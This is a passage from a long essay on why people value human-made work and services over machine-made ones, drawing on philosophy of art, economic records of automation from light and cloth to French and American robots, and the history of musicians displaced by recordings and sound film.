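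Dutton borrows a test from the philosopher John Dewey, in which you learn that an object you had taken for an ancient carving is an accident of nature, like a piece of driftwood. Dutton says you could still call it jagged, fragile or even graceful, but no longer witty or economical. Currie similarly argues that only things somebody made can have a style. Half Dome, a cliff in Yosemite, looks as though someone had sliced it with a giant bread knife, but nobody did, so it has no style. By the same test, a generated poem could be musical and vivid but not candid or brave.

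However, people often use words they don't mean. Actors recite other people's grief, and a paid stranger writes the verse in a sympathy card. The natural reply is that someone still vouches for the words, as when a person chooses and signs the card, making its message her own.

That reply rescues the argument, but it also applies to text written by a program. If the widow asks a program for thirty poems and keeps the one that is true of her husband, she can mean it at least as much as the sender means the card. A condolence letter written by a program can be sincere in the same way. The recipient lacks evidence that the sender spent half an hour thinking about her, but a supermarket card doesn't provide much of that either.

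The Korean ballad that topped the Melon chart shows how this argument differs from Dutton's. Its two songwriters wrote the words themselves, so a listener who feels that they are speaking to him is largely right. But nobody sang it, so a listener who admires the singing is in Smith's position.

A graphic designer writing in Organise Magazine's *Digital Nosebleed* (2025) calls the demand for human intent absurd, noting that artists have given brushes to elephants and to the wind. The designer also finds art in barrels rusting on wasteland. Things nobody meant can indeed be beautiful, and much of what people want from a picture or a dance track doesn't involve a message. But an object like a rusting barrel doesn't make people feel understood, so the argument from communication covers only works that people take as coming from someone, such as love songs, memoirs and sermons.

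### The one that was there

Even a perfect copy of an artwork lacks the original's history. Benjamin (1936), in *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, describes this as the original's "unique existence at the place where it happens to be". A photograph of an old bronze, for example, lacks the patina that chemists can analyse and the chain of owners that historians can trace. Benjamin called this missing quality the work's "aura", and thought that mass reproduction was destroying it.

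Benjamin also saw a benefit in the loss of aura. He argued that aura came from religion and magic, and that copying freed art from a "parasitical dependence on ritual". Some new arts, such as photography, had no originals in the first place. A photographer can make any number of prints from a negative, so it makes no sense to ask which is the authentic one.

Benjamin distinguishes originals from copies, whether a person or a machine made the original. Every stream of a human singer's recording is already a copy, so Benjamin's argument gives a listener some reason to prefer a concert to a stream, but none to prefer a streamed singer to a streamed machine. A generated picture that a family prints once and keeps in the kitchen for sixty years will pick up stains and a history like any other object. A wedding ring probably came from a factory, yet few owners would swap theirs for an identical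 one. This attachment differs from the exclusivity premium that Imas describes, because it doesn't depend on anyone else wanting the ring.

The special standing of originals may be temporary. Currie (1998), in *Art works, ontology of*, suggests that if people routinely made perfect copies of paintings, they would come to see the originals much as they now see the handwritten manuscripts of novels. Collectors pay a lot for these manuscripts, but nobody needs one to read the novel. People would still have a reason to treasure an original painting, as a relic of the person who made it.

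### What the work does for the worker

In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Karl Marx describes a labourer who makes things that belong to someone else, on someone else's orders, and only in order to live. When nothing forces him to work, he avoids it "like the plague". Marx thought such a worker was missing the activity that most makes people human. He argued that bees and beavers build what they immediately need, whereas people also make things when they need nothing, and try to make them beautiful. If free and conscious activity is the purpose of human life, people who lack it live badly even when they are well paid.

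This helps explain why people can lose more than their pay when a machine takes over work they would have chosen anyway. It doesn't explain why people treat songs differently from shirts, however, because a bored copywriter is alienated in Marx's sense, while a joiner with his own workshop may not be. Marx complained that machinery pushed some workers into cruder labour and turned others into machines, but he attributed this to the work belonging to somebody else.

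William Morris, the Victorian designer and socialist, wanted to do away with the division between art and manual work. In *Art and Labour*, he counted as art any beauty that people produce by labour, "both mental and bodily", so a well-made chair qualifies as much as a painting. He argued elsewhere that such labour has to be voluntary, and that people do it partly for its own sake and partly in the hope of pleasing whoever will use the result. Morris did not oppose machines as such, and in *Signs of Change* he expected them to prove a blessing once society had got rid of the institutions that kept workers from benefiting.

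The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have made the argument more precise. As Scripter (2024) explains in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, they hold that an achievement depends on the value of the result, how far the person brought it about, how much effort or commitment she put in, and whether she acted freely. Automation can weaken all of these except the last, even when nobody loses a job. An illustrator who used to draw book covers and now corrects the fingers on AI-generated ones may earn the same salary for equally good covers, but she has lost what Danaher and Nyholm would call an achievement, because the covers are much less her doing. Their own example is an Amazon warehouse worker who walks a route that an algorithm has planned.

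Scripter replies that the argument shows that some achievements will disappear, but a net loss follows only if automation removes more chances for achievement than it creates. Philosophers can't establish that premise by reflection. New tools may spread achievement to more people or replace one kind with another. Scripter also finds the warehouse an odd example, and thinks that people who take orders from software are better described as losing autonomy.

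The maker's enjoyment also gives a buyer no obvious reason to pay. A novel isn't better because its author loved writing it, and enjoying the work doesn't entitle a potter to a living. The argument is mainly for bystanders, who may think a society is worse if few of its members get to do absorbing work. One response would be to shorten the working week so that people can write and make pots unpaid. Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, whom Scripter discusses, see a limit to that kind of comfort, because people at work could no longer sensibly aim to produce valuable results if machines would produce them all anyway. Hobbies may be less vulnerable to this problem, since few people take one up because the world needs the result.

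### Someone to answer to

Some services seem to require a person because another person is part of what the client wants. Benjamin compared a magician with a surgeon to explain the difference between painters and cameramen. The magician lays a hand on the sick man and relies on personal authority. The surgeon cuts into him and, at the decisive moment, does not face him "man to man". A robot with a steadier hand than the surgeon's would serve a patient under anaesthetic better, but a patient who has just heard a bad diagnosis may want the doctor to sit down with her.

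Suppose a client tells her therapist something she is ashamed of. Besides professional help, she gets to see that another person can know this about her and not turn away. Software could use the same technique and even the same sentences, but she would not have risked anyone's opinion of her, so she would learn less from the kind reply. The therapist can also break a confidence, feel guilty about it and lose her licence. Confession to a priest is a clearer case. For a believer, absolution has to come from someone with the authority to give it, so a machine reciting the right words could not absolve her.

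Many people who see a therapist, though, mostly want relief from problems such as poor sleep, and some would rather tell a machine because no person will know. Accountability doesn't always require a person either. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person is properly to blame, and the law can partly close that gap by making a company pay. Compensation may satisfy someone whose insurance claim went wrong, but it is less useful to someone who wants an apology. So confession almost always requires a person, while in therapy the need varies with the client.

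### Chess, a marathon, a bridge and a shop

Four cases, with a taxi ride set beside the marathon, show how far these reasons come apart.

| | Achievement | Communication | Uniqueness | Good for the worker | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess match | Strong | None | Some, as an event | Strong | Some, between rivals |
| Marathon | Strong | None | Some, as an event | Strong | Little |
| Taxi ride | None | None | None | Depends on the driver | A little |
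| Bridge | Some | Little | Grows with age | Strong for its designers | Someone must answer for it |
| Background music | None for shoppers | None | None | Depends on the composer | None |

Chess engines play better than people, but audiences still watch people play because they want to see what a person can work out with the clock running. Commentators can openly use an engine without harming anyone. A grandmaster who secretly took moves from one would play better chess but still deserve disqualification, for the same reason that Smith felt cheated by the piano recording.

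The players may feel differently from the audience. Lee Sedol, the South Korean champion of the board game Go, lost a match 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Although the public could still admire his play, he retired three years later, explaining that even the best human player was no longer at the top.

A marathon and a taxi ride can cover the same 42 kilometres. A runner who took the taxi would miss the point, because the runner chose the distance as a challenge. To a passenger who wants to catch a train, the distance is an obstacle, so the passenger has no reason to mind if the car drives itself. The difference depends on what each person wants from the trip, not on art or physical effort. The driver may have another reason to care who drives, if he likes driving or enjoys the company.

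Most people use a bridge without looking at it, much as Benjamin noticed that people take in buildings by habit and use more than by attention. A commuter wants the bridge to stay up. If software designed safer bridges than engineers do, it would be strange to put respect for human achievement, or an engineer's sense of accomplishment, ahead of people's lives. But the commuter may also want a named engineer to answer for the design if something goes wrong, so the software could do the calculations and an engineer could check and sign them.

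Music played in shops shows most clearly how machine-made work can affect listeners and composers differently. Shoppers barely hear the music, so they lose nothing when a machine takes over. The composer may lose an income and, if they enjoyed writing the music, an occupation they valued.

### Who gets credit for a skill

AbuMusab (2023), in *Generative AI and human labor*, suspects that creative work is treated differently mostly because of social class. When robots replaced car workers, educated people called it inevitable and told the workers to retrain. Fiat even advertised a car in 1979 as "Hand built by robots". Engineers had modelled the robots' movements on those of the workers, so AbuMusab argues that if generators steal from artists, robot arms stole from car workers too. He says that calls for controls became loud only when machines began to affect writers, artists and academics.

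He has a point about consistency, but people could become consistent either by no longer worrying about the illustrator or by also worrying about the car worker. The five reasons also don't simply protect the educated. They apply weakly to the composer of shop music or the engineer calculating loads, and quite strongly to a childminder. Status probably has more effect on whose achievements people notice. A gallery label, for example, names the painter but seldom the person who carved the frame.

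Craftsmen were also once defended in much the same way as singers and illustrators are today. *The Arts and Crafts Movement*, a tract from the early twentieth century, describes a revival of handcraft that insisted on "the worth of man's hand" and on emotional rather than merely technical labour. According to Morris, people assumed until the end of the Middle Ages that anything made to last would have some art in it. If he is right, the habit of expecting art from paintings but not from cooking pots is only a few centuries old, and listeners may one day accept machine-made songs as readily as they accept machine-made pots.

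Morris asked whether the longing for handicraft was "a mere reactionary sentiment". People got used to factory pots, but that doesn't settle the question. They may have found that they only ever wanted a pot, or they may have lost something and forgotten what it was like to have it. Morris believed they had lost something. Even if Koestler's charge of snobbery is true of many buyers of handmade pots, Morris could still be right about the potters.

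### More people making things

The designer in Organise Magazine complains instead that opponents of AI art don't look at what people do with the tools. For decades after 1839, the designer writes, most people regarded photography as a technical toy, because the photographer only pointed a camera and pressed a button. Dutton's account suggests that this changed as viewers gradually learned what a photographer has to decide, and so what there was to admire.

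Some work made with generators already passes the same test. The artist Häri Ren made a short animation of a blackbird by painting a backdrop in 20 layers, running some 250 frames of film through an image generator to give them a painted look, painting the eyes onto each frame by hand and writing about 400 lines of code. It took ten hours, seven of them spent on research and learning the techniques. Ren estimates that the same piece would have taken about three weeks thirty years ago. He made many choices, and it would be odd to deny that the film expresses something of his. Somebody who types "sad blackbird" and accepts the first result has chosen very little. Most uses fall somewhere between these two, so viewers learn very little about how much of a work a person did from knowing that it involved AI.

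Cheap tools also let people make things they never could before. One friend of the designer teaches neglected children who had never produced more than a doodle, and who could now put what they imagined on a canvas. Another friend spent years inventing a card game but can't draw. A card game needs many illustrations, and the designer has usually paid £500 to £1,000 for each finished one, so without a generator the game would probably never exist. If the friend could never have hired an illustrator, no illustrator loses a fee when he uses a generator, and he gets to finish something he cares about.

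Here the good of making things, which Marx and Morris valued so highly, counts in favour of the machine. How much it counts depends on what the newcomers do. The inventor of the card game did years of work himself and needed help only with the pictures. A child who describes a dragon and watches it appear has had an idea and some fun, but has not learned to draw and may or may not later want to. Unlike a professional illustrator, the children also don't need an audience, and cheap tools can produce pictures much faster than people can find time to look at them.

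## Price, wage and job records from mechanised physical work

People usually defend machines that replace workers by saying that everyone else gets the product for less. For a few goods, price and wage records go back two centuries or more, far enough to check how much prices fell and what happened to the people who used to make those goods. The records don't show what anybody thought of the machines. But if prices had barely fallen, or if the change had left most people worse off, it would be hard to believe that the public likes machine-made goods because they are cheap.

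### The price of light

In the mid-1990s the American economist William Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of firewood and measured the glow with a light meter. He then did the same with sesame oil in a Roman lamp, as the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes. He chose light because it is one of the few things people have always wanted that has not changed. A lumen, the unit of visible light, is the same whether it comes from a candle or a bulb. Nordhaus calculated how long people had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, which a candle giving off about 13 lumens produces in 77 hours and a modern bulb in a little under one.

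According to figures in Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*, workers needed 5.4 hours to earn the price of a given amount of light in 1800, about 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992, a roughly 45,000-fold drop.

Part of that fall occurred because an hour's pay bought more of almost everything in 1992. Light became about 3,400 times cheaper relative to other goods, according to *The Price of Nails since 1700* (Sichel, 2017). The remaining factor of about 13 is roughly how much more an hour's pay could buy in general.

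Ordinary price statistics miss nearly all of the fall in the price of light. They track the prices of whatever people bought to make light, and by that method the price rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992, according to The Economist's *The trouble with GDP* (2016). Measured in cents per lumen-hour, it fell more than a hundredfold.

The error arises when people switch products. Suppose a candle costs 10 coins and gives 100 lumen-hours, and then a new lamp gives 1,000 lumen-hours for 10 coins' worth of fuel. Households that switch get ten times as much light for their money. But a statistician who replaces the candle with the fuel in the price index records no change in price. If the fuel later goes up to 12 coins, the index rises by 20%. The error multiplies with each such switch. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated that traditional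 indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

Buyers can see without a price index that a bulb is brighter than a candle, but they get used to it, and few people who turn on a lamp today feel that they have saved five hours' work.

Light is an imperfect example of automation, however, because much of the gain came from lamps that turned more of their energy into light, which didn't require machines to take over anyone's work. Some people did get rid of the chore of making candles. In May 1743 the household of the president of Harvard spent two days making 78 pounds of tallow candles, and six months later it had burned them all.

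Nails are closer to the shirt, because machines have taken over making them but the product has hardly changed. A smith needed about a minute to forge one nail. Sichel roughly calculates that if one worker today can look after four machines, each making 350 nails a minute, output per worker is 1,400 times what it was. This leaves out the people who make the steel and the machines. The price fell by much less. By the middle of the twentieth century, nails cost about a fifteenth of what they had two hundred years earlier, relative to other goods. That was still enough to change how people treated nails, which were so valuable in the eighteenth century that people would burn down an abandoned building to recover them.

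### More cloth and, for a while, more jobs

By Bessen's figures, a yard of American cotton cloth took about a thirtieth as much labour in 1900 as in 1800, but demand grew so fast that the mills kept hiring. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) estimates that a 1% price cut raised sales of cotton cloth by about 2.1% in 1810 but by only 0.02% in 1995, when most people already had all the clothes and curtains they wanted. Machines continued to save labour, and the number of production workers in American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for some of the loss, especially since the mid-1990s. Steel and cars also added jobs for decades before losing them, and employment in cars peaked nearly a century after employment in textiles.

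The estimates for 1810 and 1995 come from a smooth curve fitted to the whole history, and a curve of that shape would fit almost any product whose sales rose sharply and then levelled off. The job counts don't depend on the curve.

A study of two centuries of technology, summarised in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*, found a similar pattern across many industries. From 1910 onwards, increases in the patents relevant to an industry were associated with employment growth 8 to 11 percentage points higher over ten years. Occupations also grew faster when new technology heavily affected a few of their tasks than when it moderately affected all of them.

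These are counts of jobs, though, and the new jobs often went to different people from those who had lost work. For example, a hand-loom weaver in Lancashire was not helped when a Massachusetts mill hired a farmer's daughter.

### The hand-loom weavers

Mechanised spinning at first raised the earnings of Lancashire's hand-loom weavers. In the 1780s factories began to spin cotton into yarn so cheaply that employers needed many more weavers to turn it into cloth. Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that the high earnings of this "golden age" helped to end it. The more a weaver earned, the more an employer could save by replacing him, so even a rather inefficient power loom became worth developing. The early looms saved employers just enough to be worth installing.

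In 1806 hand-loom weavers earned about twice as much as workers in cotton factories. By 1820 they earned 25% less, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), which summarises research by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. The purchasing power of weavers' pay fell to about a quarter of its peak and then kept falling.

Hundreds of thousands of weavers stayed in the trade despite very low wages, and their number did not start to drop until the 1830s. For at least the first two decades of the century, the cotton factories grew too slowly to take many of them. Machines had already taken over spinning, and no other industry was booming nearby. Some weavers also seem to have turned down factory jobs that paid more, because the mills were dangerous and because at home they could choose when to work.

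The early fall in weavers' pay probably had other causes besides the power loom. Plain weaving was quick to learn, so the good years had drawn many newcomers into the trade, and the Napoleonic Wars disrupted exports. The usual estimates are that Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820, far too few to do all the weavers' work. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered, since power looms multiplied in the 1820s and 1830s.

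Other British workers did not obviously do well either. Real wages across the economy stayed roughly flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s, while factory owners made huge profits. Cheaper cotton must have helped anyone who bought it, but most working families spent far more on food than on cloth. Cotton also made up 42% of the value of British exports in the mid-1810s, so many of the buyers who gained from the lower price lived abroad, far from the weavers who lost by it.

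### What the Luddites asked for

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Many of their demands concerned pay and how employers used the machines, though people now use the word for anyone who dislikes technology. The stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire had worked at knitting frames for generations. They wanted employers to stop cutting piece rates, hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and selling shoddy stockings cut from wide pieces of fabric, and they often spared the frames of employers who complied. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, did want to get rid of the machines that were replacing them, and in Lancashire crowds attacked mills that had power looms.

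The government sent some 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813. Judges sentenced other machine-breakers to transportation to Australia. Peaceful methods also achieved little for the workers. Trade unions were illegal, a bill to protect the knitters passed the House of Commons but failed in the Lords, and in 1814 Parliament abolished the old apprenticeship rules.

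It is hard to tell whether neighbours with no stake in the trade sided with the machine-breakers. Magistrates offered large rewards but got few informers, which could mean that people sympathised with the Luddites or feared them. Almost everyone in a knitting village had relatives in the trade or customers who did, so the villagers' silence is weak evidence of what people with no stake thought, and there were no opinion polls of the rest of the country.

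### French factories

In *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020) tracked prices, profits and jobs at the same French manufacturing firms between 1994 and 2015. They found that a 10% increase in automation led to 2.8% more jobs, 3.7% more sales, 7.8% more profit and 0.5% lower prices.

The small fall in prices is just as interesting as the rise in employment, though it has attracted less attention. By these figures, if a firm that makes a profit of 10 euros on sales of 100 euros automates 10% more, its owners gain 78 cents and its existing customers save about 50 cents. The customers' share of the gain is smaller than in the example of the shirt at 20 coins, where competition passed on the whole saving.

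Measuring the effect of machines on jobs is difficult because a firm that expects good sales may buy machines and hire people at the same time. The machines would then seem to have created jobs that really came from the sales. In a 2021 version of the paper, with data to 2017, Aghion and colleagues deal with this by studying firms that import their machines. When German makers of a certain machine get better at making it, for instance, they sell more across Europe, and a French firm that already buys from them gets more for its money. A similar French firm that buys from another country does not, so the researchers compare what happens next at the two firms. They measure the machine makers' improvement by sales to European countries other than France, so that a French boom cannot distort the measure. The comparison works only because French firms seldom change suppliers. Firms that imported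 machines for 15 years had the same main supplier for about 13 of them.

The later version estimates an elasticity of employment of 0.43 for firms and about 1.01 for whole industries. Its price estimates are also larger, between −0.10 and −0.20, so 10% more automation was associated with prices 1% to 2% lower. These are less secure than the job estimates because they rest on correlations. The method based on imported machines was too imprecise to measure industry prices directly. The estimates also refer to the prices manufacturers charge, some of them to foreign customers, and shops may keep part of the saving.

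Some workers lost their jobs even when employment rose. After a large purchase of machines, firms both created and destroyed more jobs than before. Automation at best slowed the decline in low-skilled employment, which by 2017 had fallen by about 33% at firms that had automated more in the late 1990s and by about 45% at firms that had automated less.

The study also counts nearly all industrial machinery as automation, including pasta machines and chemical mixers, and some of that machinery helps workers more than it replaces them. A still later version, *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023), uses the more accurate term "modern manufacturing capital".

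### American robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the United States in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They studied only industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, paint and assemble, and compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. An area where many people built cars was more exposed to robots than an area where many people made furniture, because carmakers bought far more of them. A local slump might also affect how many robots firms bought, so they predicted each area's exposure from the robots that the same industries had installed in Europe, to keep such local events out of the comparison.

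Acemoglu and Restrepo found that for each additional robot per thousand workers, the share of the population in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages fell by 0.77%, compared with less exposed areas. These figures overstate the national loss, because people in other areas could buy the exposed areas' products more cheaply and spend the savings. After allowing for this trade, they estimated that employment fell nationally by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42%. The national estimate depends on their model of how areas trade with one another, while the local one comes more directly from the data.

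### Why the two studies disagree

A French firm that automates can cut its prices and take customers from its rivals. If those rivals are also French, the jobs they lose offset the jobs the firm adds, but if they are Italian, French employment rises and the jobs are lost in Italy. Aghion and colleagues tested this by splitting industries according to how much they compete with imports. The elasticity of employment with respect to automation was 0.40 in industries facing a lot of foreign competition and 0.17 in the others, which was not statistically different from zero.

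A calculation in the same study points the same way. In one of its estimates, 1% more automation raises an industry's sales by 0.923% and lowers its prices by 0.178%. If $\sigma$ measures how readily buyers switch between versions of a product, then

$$\sigma = 1 + \frac{0.923}{0.178} \approx 6.2.$$

So a price cut of 1% would have to increase the quantity sold by about 6%. Buyers respond that strongly when choosing between, for example, French and German versions of the same product, for which a standard estimate of $\sigma$ averages 7.5. They respond much less when choosing between different kinds of goods, such as furniture and cheese, for which $\sigma$ is close to 1. So French industries could hardly have grown so much without winning customers from foreign competitors.

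Aghion and colleagues suggest that the French and American results differ partly because American manufacturers sell more of their output at home, where the rivals they displace are more often American too. They also acknowledge that their results don't measure total employment across countries, so some of the jobs gained in France may have been lost in neighbouring countries.

The two studies also count different things. A count of everyone at work in an area, unlike a count of factory jobs, includes the hairdresser who loses customers when a plant lays people off. But this can't be the main explanation, because Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) compared French local areas in *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* and found that employment and wages rose where manufacturers had invested more in modern machinery.

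The kind of machine probably matters more. Robots make up a tiny part of the equipment in the French study, and they are designed to do a worker's task without the worker. *Competing with Robots* (2020), by Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo, found that French firms that bought robots hired more people, but their competitors shrank and total employment in the industry fell. For robots, then, France looks much more like the United States.

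### What happened to the individual workers

A firm can grow after automating while some of its former workers do badly. *Beyond Skills* (Mileni Munari, 2025) summarises two Dutch studies that followed individual workers through tax and employment records. In the first, people who already worked at a firm when it automated lost a total of 9% of a year's wage over the next five years. The loss came mainly from time out of work, including early retirement, and those who stayed in work had no lasting drop in pay. The second study found that robots lowered the earnings of people in routine jobs and benefited their colleagues. It also found losses among workers at competing firms that had not bought robots.

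Mileni Munari's study of French manufacturing between 2003 and 2019 compares firms that automated with firms that didn't. Low-skilled workers at the automating firms gained 5% in wages relative to similar workers at the other firms, and high-skilled workers gained 7%. Because these gains are relative, pay could have risen at the automating firms, fallen at the others, or both. Either way, a worker may be worse off when a rival's factory automates than when her own does, and she may never learn that automation affected her pay.

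Losing 9% of a year's wage is serious, but far milder than what happened to the hand-loom weavers. Dutch workers have pensions and unemployment insurance, and most could look for work in other industries. The weavers had very little financial support and very few other jobs to turn to, which suggests that the harm from a machine depends heavily on what a displaced worker can do next.

### Whose shopping got cheaper

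Price cuts on manufactured goods probably help poorer households most relative to income. Aghion and colleagues matched French industries to household spending and found that industries that relied more on automation had customers with lower average incomes. A small price cut saves a household money in proportion to what it spends on the product. Suppose one household has 1,000 euros a month and spends 300 on factory goods, while another has 4,000 and spends 600. A 2% price cut saves the first 6 euros, or 0.6% of its income, and the second 12 euros, or 0.3%. The richer household still saves more money, and if it owns shares in the manufacturer, it also gets part of the extra profit. Aghion and colleagues inferred the benefit to poorer households from what they buy and did not measure what each group saved.

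These savings are small, while a displaced worker can lose months of pay or, in the weavers' case, a livelihood. But at any given time most people, like the baker next door to the weaver, get the savings without being displaced, so machine-made goods can be popular even if almost everyone the machines displace resents them. The records are consistent with this, although prices and wages can't prove what people thought.

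The economist David Ricardo had made his fortune on the stock exchange and did not depend on weaving for his living. At first he believed that machinery was bound to benefit workers along with everyone else. He changed his mind as weavers' wages collapsed, according to the MIT Stone Center, and in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* conceding that workers' hostility to machines was "not founded on prejudice and error". He still opposed discouraging machinery, because he thought that capital would go abroad and take the demand for labour with it. Two centuries later, Aghion and colleagues give much the same warning about French factories.

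## Market records from creative work, from recorded music to generative AI

Between about 1900 and the 1940s, recordings replaced much of the music that people had once paid musicians to perform. Weavers had gone through a similar change a century earlier, but they left little evidence of what the public thought about their machines. Musicians left more because they had a strong union and the change came later. The records for generative AI cover only about four years, but some are very detailed.

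### Sousa against the phonograph

In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), the American composer and bandleader John Philip Sousa attacked phonographs and player pianos. He predicted that children would stop practising once a machine could fill the house with music. Amateurs would then disappear, and their teachers would have no pupils. He asked whether mothers would still sing lullabies and whether the "national chest" would shrink for lack of singing. He also granted that the best machines gave some pleasure to families without the time to learn an instrument or go to concerts.

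Sousa then objected that a company could put his marches on a cylinder or a paper roll and sell thousands of copies without paying him. A federal appeals court had just ruled that a perforated roll wasn't a copy of the sheet music, since nobody reads music from one. At a congressional hearing, the inventor of one machine told Sousa that the Constitution let him use Sousa's compositions without paying, but agreed that patents protected his own invention.

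Sousa admitted that personal interest partly swayed him. His essay was part of a campaign to change copyright law, according to *John Philip Sousa and ‘The Menace of Mechanical Music’*, and his own band made many recordings. In 1909 Congress gave composers a right to payment for mechanical copies but gave performers nothing, according to a history by the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), a body that grew out of a later dispute. It is hard to tell how far payment could have answered Sousa's objection. He wrote that if the courts let him control his compositions, his name might appear less often in the machine companies' catalogues, so he may have wanted more than a fee.

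### The cinema orchestras

Silent films needed live music. By 1926 around 22,000 musicians worked in American cinemas, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in Allegro, the magazine of the New York musicians' union. Then studios began to put the music on the film itself, and most cinemas no longer needed musicians.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) used union records to measure job losses among theatre musicians. Every working member of the American Federation of Musicians paid 2% of their income into a defence fund. In the year to mid-1929, 19,780 theatre musicians paid. Two years later only 9,795 did, a fall of about half. The losses came in ordinary cinemas, which had employed one to seven musicians each. The grandest theatres, which also put on concerts and variety shows, kept their orchestras of 50 to 75 players.

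The Depression began during the same two years, so some of those musicians might have lost their jobs anyway. To separate the two causes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) also studied Washington, D.C., where every cinema had installed sound and where it believed the slump had done less damage than in any other city of that size. Sound had still displaced 108 musicians, or 60% of the total, in theatres for white audiences, and 21, or 91%, in theatres for Black audiences. This is good evidence that sound film caused most of the job losses. Britain had no comparable figures; in July 1931 the minister of labour told Parliament that 4,478 musicians were registered as unemployed, but she could not say how many had lost their work to sound film (Hansard, 1931).

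Less careful estimates were much higher. TIME's *Music* (1929) put the number of musicians already out of work at 35,000, well above the total who had played in cinemas.

Sound film also created jobs. A silent projector needed one man and a boy, but under most union agreements a sound projector needed two licensed operators. Membership of the union that included projectionists rose from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and the big cinema chains claimed that they had hired more operators than they had dismissed musicians. In Washington, though, the number of operators hardly changed. The new operators did not come from the orchestras. The closest work for a displaced musician was recording soundtracks, which employed only a few hundred people, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *American Federation of Musicians*.

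Cinema owners saved a lot of money by replacing musicians with sound equipment. The equipment cost between $9,000 and $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost close to $50,000 a year, so a theatre that dismissed its orchestra could recover the cost in less than four months. A small cinema with three players took longer. At $75 a week each, the lower end of the Washington scale, the players cost $11,700 a year, so dismissing them would pay for the equipment in roughly nine to fifteen months, not counting any extra wages for projectionists.

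### What audiences did, and what they signed

Audiences liked the talkies. Allegro gives weekly attendance as 50 million in 1926 and 90 million in 1930. Figures for the period vary, and attendance had been rising before sound arrived, but they show no sign that people stayed away because they missed the orchestra. The film historian Alan Williams, quoted in *Exhibition*, calls it a great mystery that audiences gave up silent films so suddenly after showing no dissatisfaction with them. Part of the answer may be that people whose local cinema had only a pianist could now hear a full orchestra, as well as the actors' voices.

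That also makes attendance an imperfect measure of approval, because people who wanted to hear the actors but preferred live music had to accept the recorded music too. It isn't clear that audiences shared in the savings. Ticket prices fell steeply in the early 1930s, but the Depression would have pushed them down anyway.

The union tried to turn the public against what it called canned music. From 1929 it bought newspaper advertisements showing a robot plucking a harp, and in 1930 it began asking readers to join a Music Defense League. It spent over $500,000, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. In one advertisement, the union wrote that the robot "can make no music of himself". According to Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018), the campaign ran in 617 newspapers, and the union claimed in one advertisement that 1,785,229 people had joined in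 sixty days.

The number came from the union, and filling in a form took almost no effort. But the union had only about 110,000 members, so even allowing for some exaggeration, most of the people who signed must have had no job at stake. Very likely many of them also went to the talkies, since they could wish the musicians well and still enjoy the films.

By 1936 the advertising had failed, and the New York local tried pickets and a boycott instead. It printed 50,000 buttons but got few results, and gave up in July 1937. In a letter to the *New York Times* during that campaign, the local denied that it was fighting canned music and said it wanted work for people whom the owners had dismissed "in order to swell profits". The musicians had appealed to the soul of music when they addressed audiences in 1930, and to lost wages a few years later. Both concerns may have been sincere, but the episode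 shows how hard it is to separate them by what makers say.

The soundtracks that replaced the orchestras were recordings of people playing. Audiences in 1930 showed that they could do without a player in the room, but the talkies are not evidence of whether they would have accepted music with no player at all.

### What the musicians won

On 1 August 1942 the union stopped its members from making records. About 136,000 musicians took part, according to *When Musicians Went on Strike — and Won* (2022), an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin. The union's president, James Petrillo, at first made no demands that the companies could meet. His stated aim was to destroy the recording industry because it took work from live players, according to Brooks (1997), a review of a history of the dispute. He did not propose terms until February 1943. Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music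 Industry* lists them as a fee on every disc and every jukebox, to pay for free live music and reduce unemployment.

The companies used up their stock of unreleased recordings, and some had singers record with a choir instead of a band. Frank Sinatra made several records this way. The government had just cut the supply of shellac, a main ingredient of records, by 70% because of the war, which helped the union. Decca signed in September 1943, and the last two large companies, RCA and Columbia, followed in November 1944.

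Decca agreed to pay a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record, and up to 2.5% on the most expensive ones. Even if Decca had passed on the whole fee, the 35-cent record would have cost less than 1% more. The money went into a fund, not to the people who had played on the records. The fund hired union musicians to give free public concerts, so it paid for some of the live playing that recordings had displaced.

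The companies paid the fund a modest $4.5 million between 1943 and 1947, or about $31 for each of the 147,000 members the union had in 1944. A cinema musician in Washington had earned more than twice that in a week in 1931. Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) criticises the bargain because the ban had cost the strikers millions of dollars in wages. An article in Jacobin is much more favourable and calls the fund the country's largest employer of musicians for decades. Both judgements may be fair, since few organisations employ many musicians and even a small fund could be the largest employer.

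Congress made the original fund illegal in 1947. After a second strike in 1948, the union and the companies set up an independent fund, which still exists, but the cinema jobs never came back.

### Portrait painters

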